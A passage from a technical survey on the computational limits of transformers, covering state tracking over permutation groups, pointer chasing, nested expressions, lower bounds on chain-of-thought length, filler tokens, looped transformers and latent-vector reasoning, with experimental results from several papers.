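In every row, the trained networks match what one round of counting gives. They reach the ceiling only where one round of counting also reaches it. The collapse on A5 is therefore weaker support for the theorem than it seems, because the same training also fell short of perfect accuracy on a group where the theorem allows it. In earlier work, Merrill and colleagues similarly found that transformers needed more layers for longer sequences on every non-commutative group they tested, not only on A5.

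On S5, the accuracy of four-layer networks fell to about 1/60 or less at 16 elements, a length at which networks of the same depth could still compute products in A5. The theory doesn't explain why they fail at shorter lengths on S5, but the larger group is probably just harder to learn.

In another experiment, He and colleagues shortened the chain by training four-layer networks to write only every second running product, or every fourth, and so on. All of these networks stayed at the guessing rate, and only the full chain worked. They conclude that a chain helps only when its length grows with the input, but a chain of n/2 steps also grows with the input. Each of its steps only has to combine the previous product with two new permutations in one pass, and networks of the same depth could track 30. The theorems allow the shorter chain, so its failure came from training, perhaps because the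 network never saw the products it had to skip.

The results for Qwen3, a family of open language models from Alibaba, need similar care. He and colleagues put the task into words. The prompt named 60 orientations of an object, gave a starting orientation and a list of rotations, and stated where each rotation leads from every orientation. The models could think for up to 2,048 tokens. For the largest, with 32 billion parameters, accuracy was as follows:

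| Group | 4 rotations | 6 | 8 | 16 | Chain replaced by filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | 62% | 37% | 29% | 4% | 1–2% |
| Z60 | 60% | 32% | 14% | 1% | 1–2% |
| A4 × Z5 | 65% | 45% | 24% | 4% | 1–3% |

Smaller models did worse with a chain of thought and no better without one. He and colleagues had expected filler to do little harm on the two solvable groups, but report that they were wrong. The models worked through all three groups step by step instead of using the shortcuts.

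Without a chain of thought, the largest model failed on four rotations. Depth can hardly be the reason, since that model has dozens of layers and a small network with two layers could track eight permutations. The small networks had trained on one fixed group, whereas Qwen3 had to look up every rotation in an unfamiliar table. The theory also doesn't explain the decline with a chain. For twelve rotations, 2,048 tokens allow about 170 per rotation, far more than it takes to write down one orientation.

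As He and colleagues stress, their theorems hold however a model was trained. But the ceiling becomes low only beyond a length that depends on the model's depth and size, and the theorems don't give that length. They therefore can't show that a particular model needs its chain of thought for a particular problem.

### The algorithms that networks learn

The measured lengths suggest that networks combine partial products in a tree. Li, Guo and Andreas looked for this directly in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. They fine-tuned language models, mainly the 160-million-parameter Pythia, on a million sequences, each containing 100 permutations of either three objects (S3) or five (S5). The models had to give the running product at every position.

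One of their tests was activation patching. They ran a model on a sequence, then on the same sequence with a different first permutation. During the second run, they replaced one layer's internal vectors, from the start of the sequence up to some position, with those from the first run. If the model then gave its original answer, the copied vectors carried the information that the rest of the computation needed. This information moves one position further with each layer in a model that works from left to right, while in a model that pairs results, the distance doubles with each layer.

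The distance grew exponentially. In a second test, a linear probe could read the product of longer prefixes at deeper layers, and the prefix length also grew roughly exponentially. Li, Guo and Andreas found no sign of left-to-right simulation, or of a constant-depth method even on S3, where one exists. So these models, like the networks on A4 × Z5, missed a shallow solution. The tree still works at these lengths, because seven rounds of pairing cover 100 permutations.

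Some models used pairing alone. Others first computed the parity of the product, using early-layer attention heads that detected odd permutations, and then used a tree-like process to compute the rest of the product. This second group learned to get parity right over the whole sequence before learning to get the products right. Models that used pairing alone were generally more accurate on longer sequences. In the others, parity stayed accurate at lengths where the full product was already wrong.

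The order of the training examples alone could determine which method a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods. Pythia models usually learned pure pairing if they had first trained on ordinary text, and the parity method if they started from random weights. Training models on parity first made them more likely to learn the parity method. The tests show that a model's behavior is consistent with an algorithm, but not that the model runs exactly that algorithm.

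Both kinds of model were accurate up to roughly the length of their training sequences and then failed abruptly. A general pairing algorithm would keep working on longer sequences until the network ran out of layers. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) found that transformers trained on S5 learn largely separate solutions for each sequence length, which may explain the failure. A network may therefore have to relearn the tree for every length.

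### Adding recurrence

The hybrid model in *Olmo Hybrid*, from Merrill and colleagues, combines attention with a recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet. For each token, this layer updates a stored matrix S:

$$S_t=\alpha_t\,S_{t-1}\,(I-2\beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})+v_t k_t^{\top}$$

The vectors k and v and the numbers α and β, both between 0 and 1, come from the current token, k has length 1, and I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. The factor 2 is what allows swaps. With k = (1, −1)/√2 and β close to 1, the matrix in brackets is almost exactly the first of these two. Without the factor 2, it would be the second:

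$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\qquad \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix exchanges two stored values. The second replaces both with their average, which loses the information about which was which. Merrill and colleagues note that three other hybrid models, Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5, use the version without the factor.

They tested the difference on short programs that swap the values of five variables and then ask for one of them. With the factor 2, a recurrent network and a hybrid stayed almost perfect up to 128 swaps, while a transformer's accuracy dropped quickly. Without it, the recurrent network got 22 percent right at 128 swaps, about what guessing gives, and the hybrid got 36 percent.

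In a harder version, the variables were pointers into a long list of bits, and the network had to return the bit that one pointer selected after all the swaps. The recurrent network struggled because its stored state was too small to hold a long list, and the transformer struggled with the swaps. Only the hybrid with the factor 2 solved the task throughout.

Other designs also extend the range. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) describes a network that got 97 percent of final states right after 256 swaps in S5, while a plain transformer did no better than guessing. At 512 swaps the recurrent network's accuracy fell to 56 percent, with large differences between runs. When each token could be any permutation rather than a single swap, it barely did better than guessing at 512 tokens.

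*Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) reports a smaller gain from feeding internal information back into the network. The feedback network solved S5 products of up to 12 permutations and half of those with 16. Its teacher, a plain transformer of the same size that had trained eight times as long, was at chance beyond 8. The feedback network could use its extra sequential computation, but it failed on sequences longer than those in its training data.

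A language model that can express state tracking may not learn it from ordinary text. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, a set of tasks in which a program updates several variables up to 64,000 times. In the easiest version, each variable keeps its first value. Progressively harder versions overwrite values, add to them, and, in the hardest, swap variables.

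The researchers first trained models with 275 million parameters directly on these tasks, using 8 to 256 updates. Transformers didn't fully learn the swaps even at the training lengths. Recurrent networks with the factor 2 learned them and stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length, but not at 64,000 updates. On the three easier versions, recurrent networks stayed accurate up to 64,000 updates.

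The researchers then tested models trained only on general text. Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, and its hybrid counterpart both scored at chance on swaps at every length and in all six formats, including program code and spreadsheets. The hybrid has layers that can express the task, so its architecture doesn't explain the failure. It had also matched Olmo 3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49 percent fewer training tokens, a gain that evidently did not require learning to follow swaps.

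Four current commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, did well on the two easiest versions but fell to chance on the two harder ones once inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. These are reasoning models, which can write out steps before they answer, so their scores don't measure what a model can do in a single forward pass.

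## Chains of lookups, nested expressions and repeated squaring

Multiplying a list of permutations in pairs takes only ten more rounds when the list becomes a thousand times longer. Other tasks that people do one step at a time vary widely in whether they allow such a shortcut. For a few, theorists believe that more steps always require more layers or more written tokens.

| Task | Sequential rounds with the best known methods |
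|---|---|
| Multiplying two n-digit numbers | constant |
| Evaluating a nested expression of n symbols | about log n |
| Following a chain of n pointers | about log n |
| Evaluating a circuit that is n gates deep | close to n |
| Squaring n times modulo a large number | about n |

### Following pointers

Suppose that each of nine cells holds the number of another cell. Someone who starts at cell 5 and follows the numbers goes to 2, 8, 1, 6, 9, 3, 7 and finally 4. That takes eight lookups, and each needs the result of the one before. A method called pointer doubling gets there in three rounds. In every round, each cell looks at the cell it points to and copies that cell's pointer. (Cell 4, the end of the chain, points to itself.)

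| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer at the start | 6 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| After round 1 (two steps) | 9 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| After round 2 (four steps) | 7 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| After round 3 (eight steps) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Doubling takes 27 lookups instead of 8, because every cell has to take part, but the nine lookups in a round happen at once.

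Chains of pointers can encode the five-cup game. Each move gets a row of five cells, and each cell points to the place in the next row where the move takes its cup. Following the ball through n moves is then the same as following n pointers. By Barrington's theorem, a fixed-depth transformer therefore can't follow chains of every length unless TC0 equals NC1.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a version of this task in which the pointers are implicit in a text. For one hop, the network finds the last earlier occurrence of the current letter and moves to the letter after it. In the string "baebcabebdea", the final "a" leads back to the previous "a" and so to the "b" that follows it. A second hop finds the "b" before that one and moves to the "c" after it. Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer with one attention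 head per layer and a constant width can make k hops with

$$L=\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor+2$$

layers. A single hop takes two layers, and each doubling of k adds one more.

They also showed that logarithmic depth is probably necessary. They compared a transformer to a network of computers that exchange messages in rounds, where no computer has enough memory for the whole input. This network can reproduce one transformer layer in a constant number of rounds. Researchers in distributed computing conjecture that it needs on the order of log N rounds to tell one ring of N points from two rings of N/2 points. If the conjecture is true, a transformer narrower than k needs on the order of log k layers to follow k hops, when k grows as a power of the input length no greater than the square root. This conclusion is stronger than the one that follows from TC0 ≠ NC1, which rules out only constant depth.

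Sanford and colleagues trained networks with 2 to 6 layers on strings of 100 letters, with up to 16 hops. Four layers handled up to 4 hops, five up to 8, and six up to 16. These depths match the formula exactly. The attention patterns also matched the intermediate jumps that doubling would produce.

The trained networks don't show that this depth was necessary, because their strings used an alphabet of only four letters. An automaton reading such a string from right to left needs to store only the letter it is looking for, so it has four states. That is too few for a non-solvable group, so constant-depth circuits can run this automaton on a string of any length and count its hops. The networks seem to have learned doubling even though a shallower method existed, much as language models learned a tree for products of permutations of three objects.

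Recurrent networks, which did well at swapping variables, are bad at this task because their state is too small to hold a long text. Sanford and colleagues proved that a recurrent network needs either k layers or a state whose size grows at least as fast as N/k⁶ for a text of N tokens.

### A limit that needs no assumption

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a depth limit outright for one kind of lookup chain, the composition of L functions that are each written out in the prompt as a table. The result depends on the order of the prompt.

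Take a hospital with two tables. The prompt first lists the room of every doctor on every day, then the doctor of every patient, then one patient's name, and last of all a day. The question is which room the patient should go to. With three layers this is easy:

1. The position with the patient's name looks up the doctor.
2. The position with the day reads the doctor's name from there.
3. That position looks up the room for this doctor and this day.

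While processing the table of patients, the network could save a layer by having each entry fetch the doctor's room from the earlier table. But the day comes last in the prompt, and a position in a language model can read only what precedes it, so each entry would have to store the doctor's rooms for every possible day. With enough days, these rooms don't fit into the entry's vector. If the prompt began with the day, each entry could fetch only the room for that day, and doubling would work again.

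The general task has L tables, with the last one to be used at the start of the prompt. The final token supplies a missing part of the argument for every table after the first. Chen and colleagues proved that a transformer with L layers cannot solve it if

$$H\,d\,p\;\le\;n^{\,2^{-4L}}$$

where H is the number of heads per layer, d the size of each head's vectors, p the number of bits per value, and n the length of the prompt. The product Hdp is roughly the number of bits that one position can take in per layer. The result holds for any constant L, and even for an L that grows slightly more slowly than log log n.

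The proof assigns each section of the prompt to a player, and the players communicate for L rounds, one for each layer. A player may question players with earlier sections, and the answers contain at most about Hdp bits per token of the questioner's own section. The players who answer then forget the question, because a position in a transformer receives no information from later positions. Each table is also far longer than everything that follows it, so the answers can convey only a small part of it.

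Chen and colleagues then argue by induction over the rounds. After each round, they find a large collection of possible early tables that the later players can't distinguish using the messages so far. They also ensure that the remaining inputs can still lead to many different entries of the next table. After round L, the last player has received identical messages for two versions of the final table that require different answers, so it must get one wrong.

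A transformer with one more layer can solve the task with a width that grows only as a power of log n, as can a single-layer transformer that writes L intermediate results. An encoder, a transformer in which every position can read the whole prompt, needs only on the order of log L layers. The proof relies on positions being unable to read ahead, so it avoids the barrier that blocks such proofs for encoders.

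The theorem applies only when a network is extremely narrow relative to the length of its prompt. GPT-2 Small has vectors of 768 numbers. At 16 bits each, Hdp is 12,288, and the theorem would apply to a two-layer network of that width only for prompts of about 10¹⁰⁴⁷ tokens. A fixed number of lookups is also well within TC0, so the composition task has a ceiling of 1. The theorem describes a shortage of bandwidth in narrow networks, which a wide enough network avoids without more layers.

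### Nested expressions

Multiplying two long numbers takes constant depth, but evaluating expressions with brackets is harder, even when every number in them has a single digit. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied expressions using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo a prime. Modulo 7, each operation is a lookup in a table with 49 entries. The paper proves that if TC0 differs from NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers, logarithmic precision and polynomial width can evaluate these expressions at every length.

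The reason is that arithmetic can imitate logic. With 1 for true and 0 for false,

$$x\ \text{and}\ y = x\times y,\qquad \text{not}\ x = 1-x,\qquad x\ \text{or}\ y = 1-(1-x)\times(1-y)$$

so any logical formula becomes an arithmetic expression with the same value. A circuit of logarithmic depth can in turn be written as a formula. A formula has to repeat a gate's whole derivation wherever the circuit reuses its output, but at depth c log₂ n this produces at most n^c copies of the inputs. A shallow method for expressions would therefore solve everything in NC1.

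Depth of nesting alone doesn't make an expression hard. Consider

$$((3\times2+5)\times4)+1 \;=\; 3\times2\times4\;+\;5\times4\;+\;1$$

Each number contributes a term, multiplied by all the factors that come after it. A circuit can compute these products simultaneously, using the method for iterated multiplication, and then add them. This works for any number of nested brackets, as long as each bracket introduces only one new number. When both sides of an operation are long expressions, multiplying out can produce exponentially many terms, so the method fails.

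A circuit of logarithmic depth can evaluate any expression. The circuit picks a bracketed part that contains between about a third and two thirds of the symbols. It evaluates that part and, at the same time, evaluates the rest once for each value the part might have. Modulo 7, that means seven versions of the rest, and the circuit keeps the one that matches the part's actual value. Each round shortens the pieces by at least a third, so the number of rounds grows as log n. Samuel Buss showed in 1987 that finding where to cut also takes only logarithmic depth. Expression evaluation is thus NC1-complete, like products of permutations of five objects.

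A transformer that writes out its steps can evaluate expressions of any length with five layers of constant width. It performs one operation, copies the rest of the expression, and repeats this until a single number is left. Feng and colleagues proved a similar pair of results for systems of linear equations. In their experiments on these two tasks and two others, transformers that answered directly mostly stayed below 60 percent accuracy, while those that wrote out steps learned the tasks and handled inputs longer than those in training. But the transformers that answered directly were trained only on final answers. Small networks also fail at multiplication when trained this way, so the low scores are weak evidence of a depth limit.

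### Circuits and repeated squaring

Splitting works for a formula because one cut leaves two parts that share a single value. But in a circuit, many later gates can use the same output, so a cut through the middle may cross hundreds of wires. Preparing for every combination of their values would require 2^100 versions or more.

The circuit value problem, which is to evaluate a given circuit on a given input, is P-complete. Any program that runs in polynomial time can be converted into a circuit of polynomial size, so a fast parallel method for evaluating circuits would speed up every such program. A transformer whose depth grows as log n, or as any fixed power of log n, still counts as a fast parallel method. Theorists believe, but have not proved, that some problems in P have no such method. If they are right, adding layers at the rate that works for pointers and permutations will not be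 enough to evaluate circuits.

Repeated squaring is a simpler task with the same apparent resistance. It starts with a number r and squares it n times, keeping only the remainder modulo N each time:

$$r\;\to\;r^2\;\to\;r^4\;\to\;\dots\;\to\;r^{2^n}\pmod N$$

A single squaring is shallow, because it is a multiplication followed by a division by N. If N is the product of two large secret primes, cryptographers assume that n successive squarings take about n sequential steps, however many processors are used. In 1996 Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed using this for time-lock puzzles, which nobody can open before a certain amount of computing time has passed.

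The assumption fails when the modulus is small. Starting from 2 and squaring modulo 11 gives 4, 5, 3, 9 and then 4 again. The results repeat every four steps, so we can tell that the thousandth squaring gives 9 without doing all 1,000. When the modulus is large and its factors are unknown, no one knows a quick way to find the length of the cycle.

Li and colleagues included both tasks in their comparison of written steps, hints and answers alone. They varied the number of layers, kept the width at 512, and trained on up to 64 million fresh examples. For circuits, the written steps gave each gate's type, its two input values and its output. For squaring, they gave each successive remainder. Models with written steps did best on both tasks, and needed only one layer for squaring. Models without them needed many layers or failed. Written steps did best even though their scoring was stricter,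 since a chain counted as correct only if the model predicted every token correctly.

The squaring result is nevertheless poor evidence that depth was the obstacle. Li and colleagues used prime moduli below 1,000 and acknowledge that this doesn't quite meet the conditions of the cryptographic assumption. Moduli this small put the task in TC0, because there are only 168 such primes and a network could count the squarings, reduce the count by the length of the cycle, and look up the answer. The networks without written steps didn't learn this method. The circuit experiment is closer to the theory, but P-completeness concerns the hardest circuits, and random ones may be much shallower than their number of gates suggests.

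### How short a chain can be

Even when a model needs a written chain of thought, the chain may be longer than necessary. Li and colleagues proved that transformers with logarithmic precision and polynomial width, given T written steps, can solve the same problems as circuits with about T gates, where each gate may itself be any TC0 circuit. The shortest possible chain therefore has about as many steps as the smallest number of these shallow circuits needed to solve the problem.

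For products of permutations, this allows some compression. Each permutation of five objects fits in 7 bits, so a block of log₂ n permutations has at most n⁷ possible contents, and a table of polynomial size can hold all the products. A model could then write one result per block, which takes about 100 steps for 1,000 permutations. The table would be impractically large, but a few layers that multiply in pairs can compute the product of a block of ten. Repeated squaring allows much less compression. If the cryptographers' assumption is correct, n squarings take about n sequential steps, and one pass provides only a fixed number of sequential steps, so the chain must grow in proportion to n.

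Some lower bounds on chain length have been proved without assumptions, but the first ones covered only single-layer transformers. Sanford and colleagues proved that a single-layer transformer needs at least k written tokens to follow k hops, unless its size grows at least as fast as N/k⁶. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) gives a lower bound on the order of √N written tokens for repeated function composition.

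Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, extended such bounds to any fixed number of layers. They assume hard attention, in which each head reads only the position with the highest score instead of a weighted average. For parity, the proof works like this:

1. Fix a small share of the N input bits in such a way that every internal vector depends on at most c of the remaining bits. The number c depends on the layers and heads but not on N. This is a relative of the argument that keeps parity out of AC0.
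2. Each written token now depends on a bounded number of free bits. Fix those as well, for one token after another.
3. If the chain is much shorter than N, most of the input is still free when every token in the chain, including the answer, has been determined.

For parity this is impossible, because flipping any free bit changes the answer. So the chain must grow in proportion to N. The same argument doesn't apply to checking whether all the bits are 1, because a single 0 makes the answer no, whatever the other bits are.

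| Task | Written steps required, up to a constant factor | A chain that works |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | N | running parity, N steps |
| Middle bit of the product of two N-bit numbers | N | the whole product in N log N steps |
| Median of N numbers | N | a list of the smaller half |
| Whether a path connects two points, given E links between V points | E log V | a breadth-first search |

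The chain for multiplication uses a Fourier transform and is much shorter than the school method, which takes about N² steps. For tasks that a finite automaton can do, Amiri and colleagues found that a hard-attention transformer needs no chain if the task is in AC0, and otherwise needs a chain that grows in proportion to the input length.

They also tested shorter chains. On parity with up to 500 bits, transformers still succeeded when they wrote only every second or third running parity, but failed when the gaps were longer. On the median task, even leaving out every second number made some runs fail. This fits the theorem, which allows a chain to shrink by a constant factor.

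Amiri and colleagues conclude that training a model to use fewer and fewer steps is likely to run into limits of the architecture. Their theorem assumes hard attention, so it doesn't establish this for parity or multiplication in real transformers. With ordinary attention, two layers can compute parity without a chain of thought, and Deng's model multiplies 20-digit numbers without one. Many trained heads do concentrate on a few positions, so hard attention is still a reasonable model of them, and the theorem may describe the solutions that training usually finds.

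An earlier result that Amiri and colleagues build on helps explain why. When an answer depends on every input bit, a transformer can represent it only with weights in a very narrow valley of the loss, where small changes ruin the accuracy. Training rarely finds such valleys on long inputs, but a chain of thought makes them much wider. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether real transformers can learn any of their four tasks with a chain that grows more slowly than the input.

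## Filler tokens, repeated layers and hidden vectors in place of words

A model can do more computation before it answers without writing more words. Researchers have tried adding meaningless tokens to the input, running the same layers several times, and feeding internal vectors back in as input. Meaningless tokens add no sequential steps, so the limits on a fixed-depth pass still hold. Repeated layers and fed-back vectors add sequential steps, so a model can get past those limits if the number of repetitions grows with the length of the input.

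### Filler tokens

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, don't depend on the question, so a model can process them in the same forward pass as the question. They provide extra positions for parallel work but no extra sequential steps.

Early tests on Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 found no benefit from filler. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) then showed that small transformers can learn to use it. In the paper's main task, 3SUM, the model gets a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every column, ignoring carries. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 are both 10.

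The networks had four layers and 34 million parameters. Half of their training examples included a chain of thought that listed the sum of every pair of strings, and the other half had dots in its place. On lists of 12 three-digit strings, these networks got 100 percent right when using dots. Networks trained to answer immediately got 66 percent, close to guessing, after five times as many passes through the data. Both kinds succeeded on lists of six strings.

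The dots allow a simple algorithm that assigns one pair of strings to each dot. One layer computes the pair's sum, the next checks for a third string that cancels it, and the answer position checks whether there was a match at any dot. To test whether the model used the dots for computation, Pfau and colleagues froze everything except the last attention layer and retrained that layer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98 percent when about 60 percent of the dots were kept.

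None of this overcomes the depth limit, because 3SUM is a shallow task. A circuit can check all triples at once and combine the results with OR gates. The networks without dots may also have had enough capacity to solve it. An earlier rough estimate by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky suggests that a transformer with 10 million parameters could handle lists of up to 10,000 strings. Pfau and colleagues consider that unrealistic for a trained network, but given the estimate, it is unclear whether the dots made the task expressible or only learnable.

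Networks had difficulty learning to use the dots. Those trained on dots alone reached about 71 percent on lists of 14, no better than networks without dots. In another test, where later steps in the training chains depended on earlier ones, eight of nine runs failed to learn to use the dots. Training worked reliably only with chains whose steps a network could compute all at once, as expected, since dots allow only parallel computation.

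Some large language models now benefit from filler without any training for it. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, placed dots or counting sequences between a question and its answer. On small systems of equations, this raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 from 31 to 61 percent and that of Kimi K2 from 18 to 36 percent. Filler before the question didn't help. Qwen 3 480B gained only slightly on one task and not at all on addition.

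They also translated the internal vectors at each layer and position into tokens. With dots, the intermediate values of the equations appeared in the same order across layers as without dots, but spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The pattern with dots is what we would expect from extra width. The task has only five successive values and DeepSeek V3 has 61 layers, so the model probably didn't lack depth.

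### The exact power of filler

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that transformers with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many filler tokens solve exactly the problems in TC0, which settles how much filler can add in principle. With filler, the vector width and the weights stay the same for all input lengths, whereas Li and colleagues' earlier construction for TC0 needed wider vectors for longer inputs and possibly different weights for each length.

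The proof uses the fact that any problem in TC0 can be written as a logical formula about positions in the input, with phrases such as "there is a position i" and "for most pairs of positions i and j". If the formula has k variables, the construction adds n^k filler tokens, one for every way of assigning positions to the variables. Each layer evaluates one more level of the formula at all these tokens at once. To evaluate "there is a position i", a token attends to the n tokens that agree with it on every other variable and checks whether the rest of the formula holds at any of them. The number of layers depends on the formula but not on n.

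Solving 3SUM means finding three positions, so using one filler token per triple would take 12³, or 1,728, tokens for a list of 12 strings. Pfau and colleagues' method needs only about one per pair, because attention can search for the third string. The proof idealises attention in the same way as Merrill and Sabharwal's earlier proofs.

### Looped transformers

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly before it answers. Each repetition feeds the block's output vectors back in as its input. An ordinary model can send information from its top layers back to its bottom layers only by writing a token and reading it.

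Merrill and Sabharwal also determined what loops add to filler. Let TC^d be the problems that circuits with majority gates can solve in depth (log n)^d and polynomial size. Then, for any fixed d of at least 1,

$$\text{polynomial filler}\;+\;O(\log^d n)\ \text{loops}\;=\;\mathsf{TC}^d$$

With d = 1, this covers multiplying permutations, evaluating nested expressions, and deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. Across all values of d, it covers every problem that has a fast parallel algorithm. Evaluating arbitrary circuits is probably not one of these problems.

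However, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that a looped model can reproduce m steps of a written chain of thought in m loops. Their construction appends m blank tokens to the input. The first loop computes the token that the original model would have written first and stores it at the first blank position. The second loop does the same for the second position, and so on. The looped model needs a constant number of extra layers and slightly wider vectors.

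In experiments, one layer run many times did almost as well as a stack of separate layers:

| Task | One layer | One layer, looped | Separate layers, same depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 three-digit numbers | 0.0% | 99.6% (12 loops) | 100% |
| 32 hops through a text of 256 letters | 49.0% | 99.5% (6 loops) | 99.6% |
| Symbolic word problems modulo 7 | 24.5% | 73.2% (8 loops) | 73.2% |

These networks could reuse the same weights at every depth with little loss. But the results don't show loops solving anything outside TC0. Addition needs little depth, the hop task used a four-letter alphabet, and the word problems had at most four levels of dependence. Each network also used a fixed number of loops, and He and colleagues point out that any constant number still limits what a model can do on the task.

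Saunshi and colleagues also trained language models on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text. They compared a model with 24 separate layers and about a billion parameters to smaller models that ran their layers several times. A model that ran four layers six times scored 57 percent on simple reasoning tasks, such as following a chain of variable assignments, compared with 48 percent for the 24-layer model. On factual questions without a source text, the looped model scored 7 percent and the 24-layer model 11 percent. A plausible explanation is that a model needs parameters to store facts but steps to follow assignments. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the total depth, so each doubling of the loops raised it by about the same amount.

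Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a larger looped model, with 3.5 billion parameters and 800 billion training tokens. Two layers turn the input into vectors e, four layers form the loop R, and two more produce the output. The loop starts from a random state s₀ and computes

$$s_i=R(e,\,s_{i-1})$$

so it receives the question again on every repetition. With r loops, the model applies 4r + 4 layers, which is 132 for 32 loops. The number of loops varied at random during training, with an average of about 32, so that users could choose it later. To save memory, the training procedure traced errors back through only the last eight loops, so it gave no direct credit for useful work in earlier ones.

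More loops improved the model's scores on reasoning benchmarks, up to the amount of computation a 50-billion-parameter model would use. Scores on grade-school mathematics kept rising after scores on easier science questions had levelled off. This suggests that the model used the extra depth, but benchmark scores can't show whether it carried out long serial computations.

### Loops behind each written token

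A model can also combine loops with a chain of thought. In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (2026) constructed networks that run one layer L times before writing each token. Each loop does one step of the computation, so L loops replace L written steps. Zhou and Lu chose the weights by hand, rather than training a model to stop writing out its steps, and proved what these networks can do. The paper has no experiments or benchmark tasks.

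These networks imitate a queue machine, a simple computer that keeps its memory in queues. At each step, the machine removes the front symbol from every queue, looks up what to do in a fixed table, and adds one symbol to the end of every queue. Such machines can run any ordinary program. A transformer without loops can imitate one by writing a token at each step that records the machine's state and the new symbols. If a queue has length 7, its front symbol is always the one from six steps earlier, so attention can find it at a fixed distance.

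Loops complicate this, because the second loop at one position can read only what the second loop stored at earlier positions. Suppose L = 3 and the queue has length 7. At position 3, the network does steps 9, 10 and 11, which need the symbols from steps 3, 4 and 5. Position 1 stored these in its first, second and third loops, so each loop at position 3 can read the symbol it needs. If the queue had length 8, step 9 would need the symbol from step 2. Position 0 stored that symbol in its third loop, where the first loop at position 3 cannot read it. Zhou and Lu avoid the problem by choosing queue lengths that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by L. With L = 3, the text contains only every third state of the machine.

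Their theorem covers any program that takes t steps and uses s memory cells. It also has a parameter k, a fixed whole number. A larger k reduces the number of tokens but takes more attention heads. L can be at most about the k-th root of s. Leaving out constant factors, the costs are:

| | One loop per token | L loops per token |
|---|---|---|
| Written tokens | t · s^(1/k) | t · s^(1/k) / L |
| Positions that attention can read | s | s / L |
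| Loops run in total | t · s^(1/k) | t · s^(1/k) |
| Stored vectors | s | s |

For a program with 10,000 memory cells and k = 2, the network writes about 100 tokens per step without loops and about one token per step with 100 loops per token. The loops shorten the text without reducing the sequential work or the stored memory.

The construction assumes that the network's memory already holds the input, with every symbol in the right loop. Zhou and Lu don't prove that reading a prompt in the usual way would store it like this, and their resource figures exclude this step. They also suspect that such networks would be hard to train when L is large. Ordinary training supplies a target for each written token but none for the L − 1 steps between two tokens. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) proposes providing more guidance by compressing written reasoning into vectors and training a looped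 model to produce them through repeated refinement.

### Hidden vectors

Coconut, a method from Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, keeps the sequence of passes in a chain of thought but removes the words. After each pass, the model uses its final internal vector as the next input instead of choosing a token. Each vector fed back adds one sequential step, just as a written token does, so a model can exceed the limit that fixed depth sets on a task only if the number of vectors grows with the input. A paper by He and colleagues applies the same test to diffusion language models, which draft a whole text and revise it over several rounds.

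A vector can hold far more information than a token. In Geiping and colleagues' model, each token is one of 65,536 possible values, which takes 16 bits to store. An internal vector has 5,280 entries of 16 bits each, or 84,480 bits in total. This extra capacity could let a model keep many possibilities open at once, whereas a written chain has to list them one by one.

Using hidden vectors in place of words may reduce the number of steps needed to search a network of links. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (Anand, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that a Coconut-style transformer of constant depth can decide whether one point leads to another in about D steps, where D is the network's diameter, the largest number of links on a shortest route between two points. The vector is a sum with one component for every point reached so far, and each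 pass adds the points one link further on. In a tree where every point leads to two others, ten passes cover 2,046 points. The best construction known for written tokens takes on the order of n² steps for n points, though that is not a proven minimum.

Anand and colleagues used such sums to store running scores. Their network receives predictions from n experts and stores the logarithm of each expert's weight as one component of a single vector. Adding to a component raises that expert's weight, and softmax turns the logarithms back into weights when the network predicts. In experiments, small transformers with such vectors made better predictions than otherwise identical ones that had to store their state as tokens.

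The gains have limits. If the points form a single line, D is n − 1, and the search takes as many steps as walking along the line. Merrill and Sabharwal's looped transformers need only on the order of log n loops however the points are connected, but they also need on the order of n³ filler tokens, or about a billion for 1,000 points. In Anand and colleagues' construction, the vectors have to get wider as the number of experts grows, because each expert gets a direction at right angles to all the others. Hidden vectors also don't make exponentially large searches possible. An ordinary program can compute each fed-back vector in polynomial time, so a model that uses a polynomial number of them can still solve only problems in P.

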